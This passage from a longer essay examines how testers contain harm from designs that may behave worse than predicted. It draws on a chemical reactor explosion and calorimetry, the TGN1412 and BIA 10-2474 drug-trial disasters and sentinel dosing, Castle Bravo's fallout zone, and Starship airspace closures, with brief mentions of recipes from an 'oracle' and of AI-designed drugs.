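The Board then had a laboratory test the recipe on samples much smaller than the chemist's. The first series used a device that was open to a larger containment vessel. Some of the liquid evaporated and cooled the rest, so the solvent reaction did not reach its full force. The next series used 116-millilitre cells and more vigorous stirring to imitate the plant's mixer. Two runs with open cells gave much the same result, but when the technicians sealed the cells, both tests of T2's recipe burst them. At the peak, the temperature was rising by 2,340°F a minute and the pressure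 by 32,000 pounds per square inch a minute. One of the cells held about 49 grams of material, and the containment vessel around it kept the burst from hurting anyone.

Tests in a cell about a ninth the size of the chemist's reactor revealed a hazard that had not appeared in 110 of his batches. The laboratory heated the mixture past its normal temperature, kept the heat in so that a small sample would behave like the middle of a large one, and sealed the cell to mimic a blocked vent. Unlike Bosch with his air-cooled reactors, the testers knew which effect of size mattered and could reproduce it at small scale.

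T2 had fitted the reactor with a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure. It had sized the disk for the gas that normal operation produces, and the disk was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. From the test results, the Board calculated that once the solvent reaction had begun, a disk of any size with that setting would probably have failed to save the reactor. If the disk had burst at 75 pounds per square inch, the intended reaction would probably have boiled off enough liquid to carry away the heat before the solvent reaction could start. T2 could have learned this from tests in a few sealed cells before it bought the reactor.

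### Calorimetry and hazard studies

Before enlarging a process, chemists look for this kind of hazard with calorimetry, the measurement of heat. They usually begin with a screening test, in which a technician slowly heats a small sample and records the temperature at which it first gives off heat, and how much. Screening is fairly cheap, but it doesn't measure gas or the highest pressure. If heat appears near the temperatures planned for the plant, industry guidance quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommends adiabatic calorimetry, which lets almost no heat escape. This test uses a larger sample and can also record how fast the reaction speeds up and how high the pressure climbs in a closed vessel.

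One of the most useful results is the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much hotter the mixture gets if it keeps all its heat:

temperature rise = heat released per kilogram ÷ heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree.

For example, if a mixture releases 300 kilojoules per kilogram and takes 2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram by 1°C, it will heat itself by 150°C, whatever the size of the vessel. Chemists can add those 150 degrees to the working temperature and test what happens in that range, since the mixture could get that hot whenever the cooling fails. They can do the same calculation and tests for an oracle's recipe.

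The guidance treats a material as stable if screening detects no heat release until at least 100°C above the highest temperature the process could reach when something goes wrong. If a reaction's speed halves with every 10°C of cooling, a 100°C drop cuts its rate of heat release by a factor of about a thousand. This generous margin is not always enough. A material that Etchells describes showed no decomposition below 270°C in laboratory tests, so it would have met the rule for use up to 170°C, but on the plant it would decompose at 153°C.

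Results also vary with sample size, container material and heating rate. The T2 tests showed a much milder reaction in open cells than in sealed ones, and a less persistent laboratory might have stopped after the open-cell tests. According to the Board, the industry generally agrees that an experienced person has to interpret each result individually.

Somebody also has to decide which conditions to test. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the process and asks what would happen if each part departed from the plan. For a batch reactor, they would consider loss of cooling, a stopped stirrer, contamination and the wrong quantity of an ingredient. One of T2's consultants said the company needed such a study during scale-up, but the Board found no evidence that anyone did one. Asking what would happen if the cooling water stopped would probably have led T2 to test the mixture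 at higher temperatures.

T2 was not unusual in this. HSE inspectors gathered data on 94 reactors at 82 British factories, and Etchells reports that fewer than half of the companies had clearly assessed their reaction hazards, though some may have done so without keeping a record. Etchells also describes a runaway reaction that destroyed a reactor with a two-inch relief vent. The reactor had needed an eight-inch vent, which has 16 times the area.

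### What 167 incidents had in common

A 2002 study by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. Runaway reactions accounted for 35% of the incidents, and contact between incompatible chemicals for 36%. Only a quarter of the incidents began in reactors. Most of the rest began in storage tanks, drums, dryers, mixers and other equipment that a test of the reaction alone would not cover.

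In more than 90% of the incidents, published literature already described the hazard. The Board could find information about causes for only 37 incidents, and just one involved a previously unknown reactive hazard. Poor evaluation of hazards contributed to 16, and failure to identify hazards contributed to 9. The Board warns that its collection is only a sample, because no single database recorded such incidents properly. These figures therefore can't be used to work out accident rates or trends.

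They do suggest that for recipes designed by people, a morning spent searching the literature would often have been the easiest way to find the hazard. This may not be true of an oracle's recipe. The chemists should still look up the known hazards of familiar solvents and ingredients, but the more novel the chemistry, the less the literature can contain about it, and the more the company has to depend on calorimetry.

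### What pilot plants catch and miss

A pilot plant splits one large increase in scale into smaller ones. If T2 had built a 100-litre version, surface area per litre would have fallen by a factor of 4.6 between the flask and the pilot, and by another 4.5 between the pilot and the full reactor. At each size, engineers can fill the vessel with hot water, time how fast it cools and compare the result with their calculation before adding anything reactive. They can then measure how much cooling the real reaction needs. If the pilot had needed steady cooling when the flask needed none, T2's owners would have had a warning at perhaps a hundredth of the full size.

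Pilot plants also introduce conditions that flask tests lack. The ingredients come from industrial suppliers, with their usual impurities, and the mixture touches steel instead of glass. If the plant recycles its solvent, as T2's did, impurities can build up from one batch to the next, which a chemist who uses fresh solvent and a clean flask every time will never see.

A pilot plant did not prevent an explosion at Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania company that made hydroxylamine, a chemical that can explode when hot and concentrated. The company developed its process in the laboratory in 1997, built a 10-gallon pilot plant, and then set up full production in a building it shared with other businesses. In February 1999 the first full-sized batch exploded, killing four employees and a manager from the business next door. Safety data sheets already described the danger, but the U.S. Chemical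 Safety Board concluded that the company had never systematically evaluated it during development. The company had therefore used the pilot plant to show that the process worked without studying how it might fail.

MFG Chemical in Georgia ran three batches in a 30-gallon reactor, then used a different recipe in a 4,000-gallon one. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one had about a fifth as much surface per litre. MFG had designed its bench tests to raise yield and cut cost, and they did not reveal a further reaction that released a great deal of heat. In April 2004, the reaction in the first full batch ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. Because the company had changed the recipe and the size together, its three successful batches provided almost no evidence about how the full-size batch would behave.

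Even a well-run pilot plant misses faults that take longer to develop than the pilot lasts. Mineral scale, one possible cause of the explosion at T2, can thicken inside a cooling jacket over years. HSE warns in its technical guidance that residues in a dryer can start to decompose after it is shut down, because the insulation holds the heat in for a long time. A pilot team that cleans its equipment every evening wouldn't find either problem.

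Engineers can deliberately test for some of these faults. They can run the pilot plant with its cooling partly blocked to imitate years of scale buildup, add likely impurities in larger amounts than they expect, or leave residue in a warm vessel over a weekend. These tests are safe only if engineers have already used calorimetry to measure how much energy the mixture can release, and the building around the pilot plant can withstand that release.

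## First-in-human drug trials and the dosing of one person before the rest

Drug developers limit the harm from a bad design mainly by giving small doses to few people. They can't scale down a volunteer's body the way a chemical engineer can scale down a plant, so even a hundredth of the normal dose is tested on a full-sized immune system.

After tests on cells and animals, a drug goes through clinical trials in phases. In phase 1, dozens of people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can learn how the body handles it and what dose people tolerate. Phase 2 tests whether it helps patients, typically up to a few hundred, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. In phase 4, after approval, researchers watch for harms that the earlier phases were too small or too short to show.

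Phase 1 has stages of its own. In a single-ascending-dose trial, each member of a small group, or cohort, takes one dose, and the next cohort takes a higher one. A cohort often has eight people, six on the drug and two on placebo. A multiple-ascending-dose trial raises the dose in the same way, but each volunteer takes the drug repeatedly, often daily for a week or more. Sentinel dosing adds a stage inside the cohort, in which doctors give the drug to one or two people first and watch them before dosing the rest.

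### Choosing the first dose

Developers have traditionally calculated the first human dose from the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals, called the no observed adverse effect level. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes the steps. Researchers measure how much of the drug was in the animals' bodies at that dose, estimate the human dose that would give the same exposure, and divide it by a safety factor. The factor should be larger if the substance is new, if its effects may be irreversible, or if the animals may be a poor guide to people.

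Alternatively, researchers can start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level, the smallest dose expected to have a measurable effect in a person. They estimate it largely from tests on human cells and from how tightly the drug binds to its target.

The two methods can give very different answers. For a drug that acts on a receptor (a molecule on a cell that responds to a signal), the share of receptors occupied at concentration *C* is, in the simplest case,

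*C* / (*C* + *K*),

where *K* is the concentration that fills half of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that animals tolerate a concentration of 500*K*, which fills 99.8% of their receptors. A safety factor of 500 sounds generous, but it leaves half of the receptors occupied. To fill only 1%, researchers would have to divide by about 50,000. If filling the receptor is harmless in the animal and dangerous in people, the safety factor gives much less protection than it seems to.

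### TGN1412 in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. The German company TeGenero developed it, hoping to treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Animal studies had suggested that the drug would mainly stimulate the T cells that restrain other T cells.

On 13 March 2006, eight men at Northwick Park Hospital in London entered the first human trial of the drug TGN1412. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. It was still enough to nearly saturate the drug's target receptors, according to *Sentinel Dosing*, a statement by Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025) for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology.

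Staff dosed the men ten minutes apart, so the eighth infusion would have begun about 70 minutes after the first. Bonate and colleagues describe headaches, fever and back pain almost immediately after the infusions. *TGN1412 10 years on*, by NIBSC, the British institute that tested the drug afterwards, reports that the men were in agony within 90 minutes. By either account, ten minutes was too short to learn much from one man before dosing the next.

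All six men who received the drug had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release so much signalling protein that the reaction damages the body's organs. They were in intensive care within 16 hours. All survived, but one lost fingers and toes. Bonate and colleagues report that all six had memory difficulties two years later.

NIBSC found nothing wrong with the batch. Its scientists added the drug to human blood cells and saw no reaction, as in the tests before the trial. But when they dried it onto a plastic plate with a hair dryer, it stimulated the cells more strongly than the most potent chemical they used for comparison. Monkey cells in the same test did not react this way. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, a review that uses the case as a warning about animal models, attributes the different reactions to a difference between the species in one type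 of T cell. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's tail, which binds to other immune cells.

Whether anyone could have foreseen the reaction is still disputed. The official British inquiry called it unpredictable, and NIBSC concluded that monkey studies would never have predicted it. But *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, notes that monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines and argues that this should have prompted more caution. Bird, Bailey and colleagues report in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that TeGenero had also listed a cytokine storm as a possible harm but presumed it unlikely. The monkeys' response may have hinted at the kind of harm to expect, but not at how severe it would be.

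### What a sentinel would have changed

If one man had received TGN1412 and the others had waited until the next day, one man would have been harmed instead of six. He would still have ended up in intensive care, and only a lower dose or a better test on human cells could have protected him.

TGN1412 was also the most favourable case for a sentinel, because it harmed everyone who took it. Suppose that a drug harms a share *p* of people within a day. Without a sentinel, six people take it and the expected number of casualties is 6*p*. With one, the other five take it only if the first stays well, so the expected number is

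*p* + 5*p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of people harmed within a day | Expected casualties, all six dosed together | Expected casualties, one sentinel first |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.06 | 0.0595 |

A sentinel therefore prevents most of the casualties from a harm that affects everyone, about 8% of those from a harm that affects one person in ten, and almost none of those from a rarer harm. Bonate and colleagues worry that a healthy sentinel gives doctors a false sense of security. Based on the table, their worry seems justified, at least for any harm that spares most people.

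### BIA 10-2474 in Rennes

The second disaster happened ten years later, after the drug had already passed many checks. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocked an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances, and its Portuguese maker, Bial, hoped to use it against pain. A contractor, Biotrial, ran the trials in Rennes, France. Volunteers took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams, and others took the drug with food. None of them had a serious reaction, according to Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*. Further groups then took it daily, at up to 20 milligrams.

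The next cohort was to take 50 milligrams a day for ten days. Bird and colleagues, statisticians who compared the approved plan with what happened, report that on 10 January 2016, the fifth day, one man developed blurred vision and a severe headache and was in hospital by evening. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the rest of the cohort their sixth dose. By late morning the first man was in a coma. Over the next two days, four of the five others on the drug developed symptoms and went into hospital. The fifth followed as a precaution. The first man died on 17 January.

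Some warnings had come earlier. Two volunteers on 10 milligrams a day had each had disturbed vision twice, and the safety committee judged the drug was not the cause. Some animals had died at high doses, and others had become weak and unsteady at doses below the toxic range, according to *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of drugs of this type. A French expert committee later questioned why healthy people had taken more than 5 milligrams, since that dose already blocked the enzyme.

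The checks on raising the dose were weak. Under the plan's main safety rule, the dose would stop rising only if at least four people in a cohort had the same kind of severe reaction to the drug. Changes in blood tests, vital signs or heart traces counted only if they affected all six people in a cohort who took the drug. The plan named no doses for the daily cohorts, so the regulator had approved the trial without seeing the 50-milligram dose. Biotrial began the cohort on that dose 18 days after the previous one finished, too soon to use the earlier cohort's measurements of how long the drug stayed in the body.

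Those measurements mattered because repeated doses can add up. If a drug's half-life (the time the body takes to remove half of it) is *h* days, a daily dose of *D* builds up towards a peak of

*D* / (1 − 2^(−1/*h*)).

If the drug's half-life were one day, daily doses of 50 milligrams would build up to 100 milligrams in the body, equal to the largest single dose anyone had taken. If the half-life were two days, the amount would pass 100 milligrams at the third dose and level off at about 170. The French committee reported that the half-life was long and grew longer at higher doses, but did not publish the figures. The single doses may therefore have tested a lower exposure than the daily doses produced, though nobody outside the investigation can calculate the difference.

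### When the harm comes after the sentinel's wait

In Rennes, only the first cohort, at the lowest single dose, had a sentinel pair, with one person taking the drug and another taking placebo 24 hours before the rest. If Biotrial had done the same for the 50-milligram cohort, the sentinel would still have been well after a day, and the others would have started. By the time he fell ill on his fifth day, they would have taken up to four doses. Being one dose behind him might have spared some of them if staff had stopped dosing at once. Bonate and colleagues call the effect of a sentinel in this trial unclear and note that the drug did not affect everyone equally, so the sentinel might have been someone who stayed well.

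To limit this kind of harm, the sentinel would have to finish the whole ten-day course before anyone else began. A stricter stopping rule would have been simpler. If one hospital admission had been enough to halt dosing, nobody would have taken the sixth dose.

Harm can take much longer to appear, as it did with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients in a trial meant to last six months. Shorter trials had not revealed its danger. In the thirteenth week, one patient's liver suddenly failed. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients developed severe liver damage, some after they had stopped taking it. Five died, and two survived with liver transplants. The drug had slowly damaged the mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply their energy.

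A sentinel would have had to take fialuridine for three months before the others started, and a trial with five such cohorts would need more than a year for the sentinels alone. This is the problem of delayed harm described earlier. The researchers had no good reason to expect a delay of thirteen weeks.

### What the European rules require

TGN1412 led the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to publish its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. The guideline covered high-risk drugs and single doses, and it introduced the minimal anticipated biological effect level as a basis for the first dose. It also called for one volunteer in each cohort to receive the drug first, followed by an "adequate period of observation". The EMA didn't specify how long this period should be, and Bird and colleagues complain that consultation had weakened this part of the text.

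The 2017 revision followed the death in Rennes and has applied since February 2018. It covers repeated as well as single doses, and plans that combine them. EMA expects a sentinel in every cohort, and one person on placebo may be dosed at the same time if there is a placebo group. Researchers must review the previous cohort's safety data, and normally its drug measurements, before they raise the dose. They must also set a maximum exposure in advance. In healthy volunteers, dosing should halt after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same cohort.

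Those last rules would have addressed the clearest failures in Rennes. The sentinel rule is a weaker remedy, because the guideline lets researchers decide how long to wait, though they must justify the wait based on the drug's behavior and their uncertainty about it.

### The dispute over repeated doses

Researchers disagree about whether trials of repeated doses need sentinels. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 57% of 63 respondents at a European meeting in 2018 had used one in such a trial. The audience generally felt that a sentinel was unnecessary if volunteers had already taken the same doses singly. That exception would have applied to the fatal cohort in Rennes, whose daily dose of 50 milligrams was half the highest single dose.

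Regulators at the meeting favoured dosing a sentinel pair one or two days before the others, depending on how long the drug stays in the body. This is also shorter than the five days in Rennes. *Clinical translation of anti-inflammatory effects of Prevotella histicola* reports a trial in which researchers reviewed a sentinel pair's first three days of repeated dosing before opening the cohort to others, which is again shorter than five days. Bird and colleagues want some trials to use several sentinel pairs, dosed at least 24 hours apart, because people vary in susceptibility. Several pairs would make it more likely that one sentinel is susceptible, but the testers would still have to wait long enough for the harm to appear.

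Bonate and colleagues argue that a blanket requirement for sentinels adds delay and cost for little benefit. They would keep sentinels for drugs with new mechanisms, steep dose responses, irreversible binding or doubtful animal data, but not for a drug that the body converts into an already approved medicine. The European guideline, which they describe as inflexible on this point, does let researchers omit the sentinel if they give a clear scientific reason, so in practice the dispute is mostly about who has to justify the choice.

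National practice differs too. Britain's regulator told the 2018 meeting that it accepts trials without sentinels if the researchers justify the omission, while Germany's regularly objects when a plan lacks one. Of 66 people who answered, 89% said that companies look for the country with the least demanding requirements. Since then, a group of Dutch research units has written a decision tree for deciding which cohorts need a sentinel, and three units have used it since 2024, according to *Sentinel dosing* (Heuberger, Jongh and colleagues, 2025). A German consensus paper, *Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications*, still treats sentinels as generally appropriate in any cohort and says researchers should justify exceptions.

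### How often volunteers come to harm

These two trials are famous partly because such disasters are rare. EMA's *Improving safety of first-in-human clinical trials* (2016) reports about 14,700 phase 1 trials in the European Union since 2005, with some 305,000 participants. About 3,100 of the trials were first-in-human. Two disasters in 3,100 trials is one in 1,550, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 430 to one in 13,000. One disaster came before the 2007 guideline and one after it, far too few to show whether the guideline helped.

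Pooled records from healthy volunteers are also reassuring. Bonate and colleagues cite a Pfizer-owned research unit where 34 of 11,028 people who took a study drug (0.3%) had a serious adverse event. The drug was responsible in 11 cases, and nobody died or had a life-threatening reaction. Older figures from the 1990s were higher, with serious event rates between 1.9% and 7.6%.

In *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (2020), Jung, Braun and Wensing pooled 12 repeated-dose trials at Bayer, their employer. Of the 496 healthy men, 370 took a drug, and none of those 370 had a serious event that the researchers attributed to it. Milder complaints affected 62% of the men on a drug and 49% of those on placebo, so doctors can learn very little from a sentinel's headache.

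Jung and colleagues acknowledge that 496 men are too few to reveal rare side effects. The sample for judging new designs is even smaller, because a fault like the one in BIA 10-2474 lies in the drug itself and the trials tested only 12 drugs, most of which acted on blood vessels. Twelve clean results are compatible with up to 22% of similar drugs being dangerous at this stage. The true share is surely much lower, given the European record, but these 12 trials can't show that.

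Experience with related drugs can also mislead. Hundreds of people had taken other drugs that block the same enzyme as BIA 10-2474 without similar harm. American and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 had damaged something other than its intended target, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

Disasters are also rare for reasons other than staged dosing. Toxicologists discard many dangerous molecules before any person takes them, and companies usually start from chemistry they partly understand. Nobody has separated the effect of sentinel dosing from the effects of animal tests, cautious first doses and hospital care.

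### TGN1412's return at lower doses

TGN1412 later went back into trials. Research after the London disaster had produced a test that could reproduce the reaction in human blood cells, so developers could estimate which doses would trigger it. They restarted at about a thousandth of the London dose and raised it in small steps. By 2014 they had reported that healthy volunteers took the drug without a cytokine storm, and *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* has since considered it for childhood leukaemia.

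Staging worked this time because the first dose was low enough. In 2006, TeGenero had also planned to start low and increase the dose, but its lowest dose was already near the top of the range in which the drug acts on people. A laboratory test made the difference because it resembled the human body in the one respect that mattered, much as the sealed cells resembled T2's reactor.

### Drug candidates designed with AI

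Drugs designed with AI now go through the same phases. In 2025, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and generate molecules, published results from a phase 2 trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with a scarring lung disease. Regulators do not appear to demand extra safety tests just because software proposed a molecule. The EMA guideline applies to all new chemical and biological drugs and does not mention AI, and the US FDA's draft guidance on AI, issued in January 2025, excludes drug discovery. An unusual molecule may still face stricter treatment, because the EMA guideline recommends larger safety factors for new substances and more caution when nobody has taken anything similar. This approach seems reasonable for honest designs, but it depends on researchers knowing enough about how the molecule works to choose the right animal, the right cell test and a long enough wait.

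## Castle Bravo and the size of a test's danger zone

Castle Bravo is the best-known case of a test that people were not kept far enough away from. The United States exploded this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons (the force of 6 million tons of TNT), but it produced 15.

Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle* gives the usual explanation. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split it and released tritium, an excellent fusion fuel, so the lithium-7 burned too.

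Radioactive fallout fell on the people of Rongelap and Utirik, on American servicemen at Rongerik, and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom later died. People on Rongelap received about 175 rads; a dose of a few hundred rads can be fatal. The US evacuated its own servicemen from Rongerik on 2 March and began evacuating the islanders the next day.

The most detailed official history disputes nearly all of the familiar account of Castle Bravo, in which planners drew a danger zone to fit the predicted explosion and the actual explosion was too large for it.

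### What the official history disputes

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) is a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, where Ristvet worked. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They relied mainly on the records of the military task force that ran the test. The task force had kept those records partly to protect the government from legal claims. The account is therefore well documented, but it comes from an interested party.

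According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the planners had asked the designers for the highest yield they should allow for, and received a figure in a message of 18 February. The task force planned to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, relied more on his own judgement. In December he had told planners to position aircraft for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved the crews.

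Other accounts fit poorly with this. The test schedule from January, which Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces, gives a range of 4 to 8 megatons. The designers may have raised their upper limit in February. But after Bravo they doubled their estimates for the next bomb, so they had evidently learned something from the size of the explosion.

Kunkle and Ristvet are more convincing about the zone. The published Danger Area was a rectangle about 335 miles by 150, and its main purpose was to stop foreign powers from learning how powerful the bombs were. Patrols could sink or shoot down intruders that did not respond. For fallout, the planners used a separate sector that started 15 miles wide at the test site, spread at an angle of 30 degrees and ran 500 miles downwind. They turned it to match the forecast winds before each test, and under the rules it could not include inhabited islands.

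Critics on the islanders' side have nevertheless suspected that the planners placed the Danger Area's eastern edge to avoid an evacuation. An early plan would have cut the people of Rongelap off from Ailinginae, where they fished and gathered breadfruit, and enforcing it might have meant moving them. The Navy decided that they were no threat to security, and the planners moved the line to just west of Ailinginae. The records support a milder complaint, that the planners chose the line for reasons unrelated to whether Rongelap was safe.

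The islanders' advocates also argue that the task force knew the wind was blowing towards Rongelap. Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, made this case at a congressional hearing in 1994. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that debris in the lower winds would soon have dropped into the trade winds, which would have carried it back west. But their own evidence shows that the midnight briefing before the test discussed Rongelap by name, and that in the most pessimistic forecast the combined winds blew towards the atoll. The planners went ahead because they thought fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive, but it reached the atoll's uninhabited northern islands within five hours.

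The historian Alex Wellerstein found the official history useful but drew a harsher conclusion. In *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he calls the disaster "utterly avoidable", despite the uncertainty about yield and weather, and blames hubris and incompetence. He sees no real evidence that anyone exposed the islanders deliberately. He also stresses that they suffered long-term harm and that their land stayed contaminated for longer than the authorities had guessed.

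### Which prediction failed

The error in the yield was large, but it should have had only a modest effect on how far the blast reached. A blast spreads its energy through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. The distance *R* at which the blast falls to a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the yield *Y*:

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*Y*₂ / *Y*₁)^(1/3).

Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the best estimate. Blast distance grows with the cube root of yield, so the blast reached about 36% further than the estimate implied. A planner who added 50% to every blast distance would have allowed for a yield more than three times the estimate.

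Fallout follows no such simple rule, because it depends on the winds, the size of the particles and where in the cloud they start. The forecasters assumed that dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. They thought anything higher would stay up long enough to lose most of its radioactivity. But the explosion lifted about 10 million tons of pulverised coral, much of it into a stratospheric cloud that spread to about 100 miles across, and grains up to half a millimetre wide quickly fell out of it. A 36% increase would have made the assumed column only about 20 miles wide.

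The forecasters had added safety margins by counting fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, including smaller particles than earlier tests seemed to require, and widening the downwind area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. None of these margins allowed for an error in the assumed shape of the fallout source. When Kunkle and Ristvet widened the forecast area to account for the real width of the cloud, it included both Rongelap and Rongerik.

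Navy scientists had measured the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton surface shot in Nevada and scaled it up to the bombs planned for 1954. After the Bravo disaster, scientists repeated the calculation with the bomb's true yield, which multiplied the Nevada distances by about 24. The resulting map still showed the inhabited atolls well clear of dangerous fallout, so the method would have failed even if the planners had known the exact yield. The process had changed with size, as heat transfer does in a chemical reactor, and wet coral also behaves differently from desert soil. The planners had put little trust in the Nevada data. An Air Force officer, Lulejian, later claimed that a simple extrapolation from Nevada would have shown the danger, but the two maps show that it would not have.

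The only earlier test of similar size, the 10.4-megaton Mike shot that the United States fired at nearby Eniwetok in 1952, had given a misleading impression of the danger from fallout. Because nobody knew how Mike's fallout would behave, the task force first moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship for three days. Monitors found no contamination on Ujelang above the natural background, but scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris. Wellerstein believes that Mike's fallout was much like Bravo's but blew out over open sea, where nobody was measuring it. The unexplained 95% was a reason to evacuate people again before Bravo, but nobody was evacuated.

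Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its expected yield. They cite Union, a 6.9-megaton test whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo. They also give the dose that each test at Bikini would have delivered to someone who stayed on Rongelap.

| Test | Yield in megatons | Where it exploded | Dose on Rongelap in roentgens |
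|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | Artificial island on the reef | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | Barge | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | Island | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | Barge | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | Barge | 1.7 |

Yield alone doesn't determine the dose. Koon, the smallest explosion in the table, contaminated Rongelap more than Union or Yankee did. Union's dose was only about 2% of Bravo's, but Union exploded over deep water and so lifted less solid debris than a bomb on a reef would. A 6-megaton Bravo would very likely have contaminated Rongelap, but these figures can't show whether the islanders would have received a small fraction of the actual dose or most of it.

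Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the public that the wind had shifted south. The task force's scientists found that the important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. A test plan needs enough margin to allow for an error of that size.

### When the zone fails together with the design

The danger described in the familiar story is real, even though the story gets Bravo's zone wrong. Suppose a design has probability *p* of doing much more than its designer predicts, and the zone has probability *z* of being too small. If these errors are independent, both happen with probability *pz*. If *p* and *z* are each one in ten, that is one in a hundred. But if the testers calculate the zone from the designer's prediction, a prediction that is too low also makes the zone too small, and the chance of both errors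 stays close to one in ten.

A designer's stated range for a bomb's yield is little help if it rests on the same mistake as the estimate itself. The January 1954 schedule in Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the designers' range for each planned device. They later fired five of these devices, of which three yielded more than their ranges allowed and one yielded less. Romeo depended even more heavily on lithium-7 than Bravo did, and it produced 11 megatons when the designers had expected 4 and allowed for up to 7. A second estimate from the same people would have repeated the error about lithium.

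As with the oracle's reactor, the remedy is a limit that does not depend on the designer. For a bomb, testers can assume that all the material that could release energy does so, including any part the designer calls inert.

Bravo shows that testers need an upper limit on how far harm could spread by each route, as well as on the energy released. The planners had a rough upper limit on the yield, and a fairly good one by the official account, but they had no equivalent limit on where the debris could go. To set one, a cautious planner would have assumed that all the debris could come down within hours and that the wind could blow in any direction.

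Such caution requires a much larger danger zone. The planners' 30-degree sector covered about 65,000 square miles, and a full circle of the same 500-mile radius covers twelve times as much. After Bravo, the United States switched to a circle 850 miles across, which covered 570,000 square miles, about eleven times the area of the old rectangle. If it was centred on Bikini, it also contained inhabited atolls such as Ailuk, and closing the sea around them would not protect the people there unless someone evacuated them.

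Testers can also make the danger zone smaller by accepting a loss of information. Dropping the Bravo bomb from an aircraft and exploding it high in the air would have greatly reduced the fallout, and using a barge would have reduced it somewhat. But Bravo was an experiment, and it had to sit on something solid because long pipes carried light from the explosion to instruments in a bunker. When the United States first dropped a megaton-class bomb from the air, in 1956, it missed the intended point by about four miles, and the scientists lost nearly all their measurements of how the bomb worked.

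### Starship debris over the Caribbean

Rocket testers face a similar choice over how much airspace to close. SpaceX tests Starship, a rocket about 400 feet tall, by launching it from Texas towards busy Caribbean air routes. Before a flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closes some airspace as a hazard area. It also prepares debris response areas, which it closes only if the rocket breaks up.

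On 16 January 2025, Starship exploded less than ten minutes after lift-off. *We're Too Close to the Debris*, a ProPublica investigation (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026), found that the FAA kept airspace closed for 86 minutes and that at least 21 aircraft appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid it. Salon's longer text of the investigation, *We're too close to the debris* (2026), explains that the FAA had placed the zone using the rocket's last known position and calculations made before launch. At least 11 aircraft were inside the zone when the rocket exploded. Another, with 283 people aboard, ran low on fuel while waiting and crossed the zone to land. Keeping a zone open until something fails causes little disruption when a launch goes well, but it leaves aircraft in danger when one fails.

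Nobody outside SpaceX and the government can check whether the zone was large enough. Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft* reports that neither SpaceX nor the FAA has published where the debris fell. SpaceX says that all the debris stayed within areas agreed beforehand and that no aircraft was at risk, but the article also reports that an FAA safety alert describes debris from past mishaps as landing within or "near" the response areas.

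A second Starship exploded on 6 March, disrupting about 240 flights, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US FAA approves licence modifications for SpaceX Starship Flight 9 mission* (2025). For the next flight, the FAA extended the hazard area from about 885 nautical miles to 1,600 (Via Satellite, 2025). In a statement quoted in *SpaceX gets updated Starship launch license but still awaits Flight 9 approval*, the FAA explained that it had required SpaceX to revise its flight safety analysis after the failures, and that the company was also about to reuse a booster for the first time. The hazard area therefore still depended partly on the designer's own analysis, but the regulator had made the designer account for both explosions.

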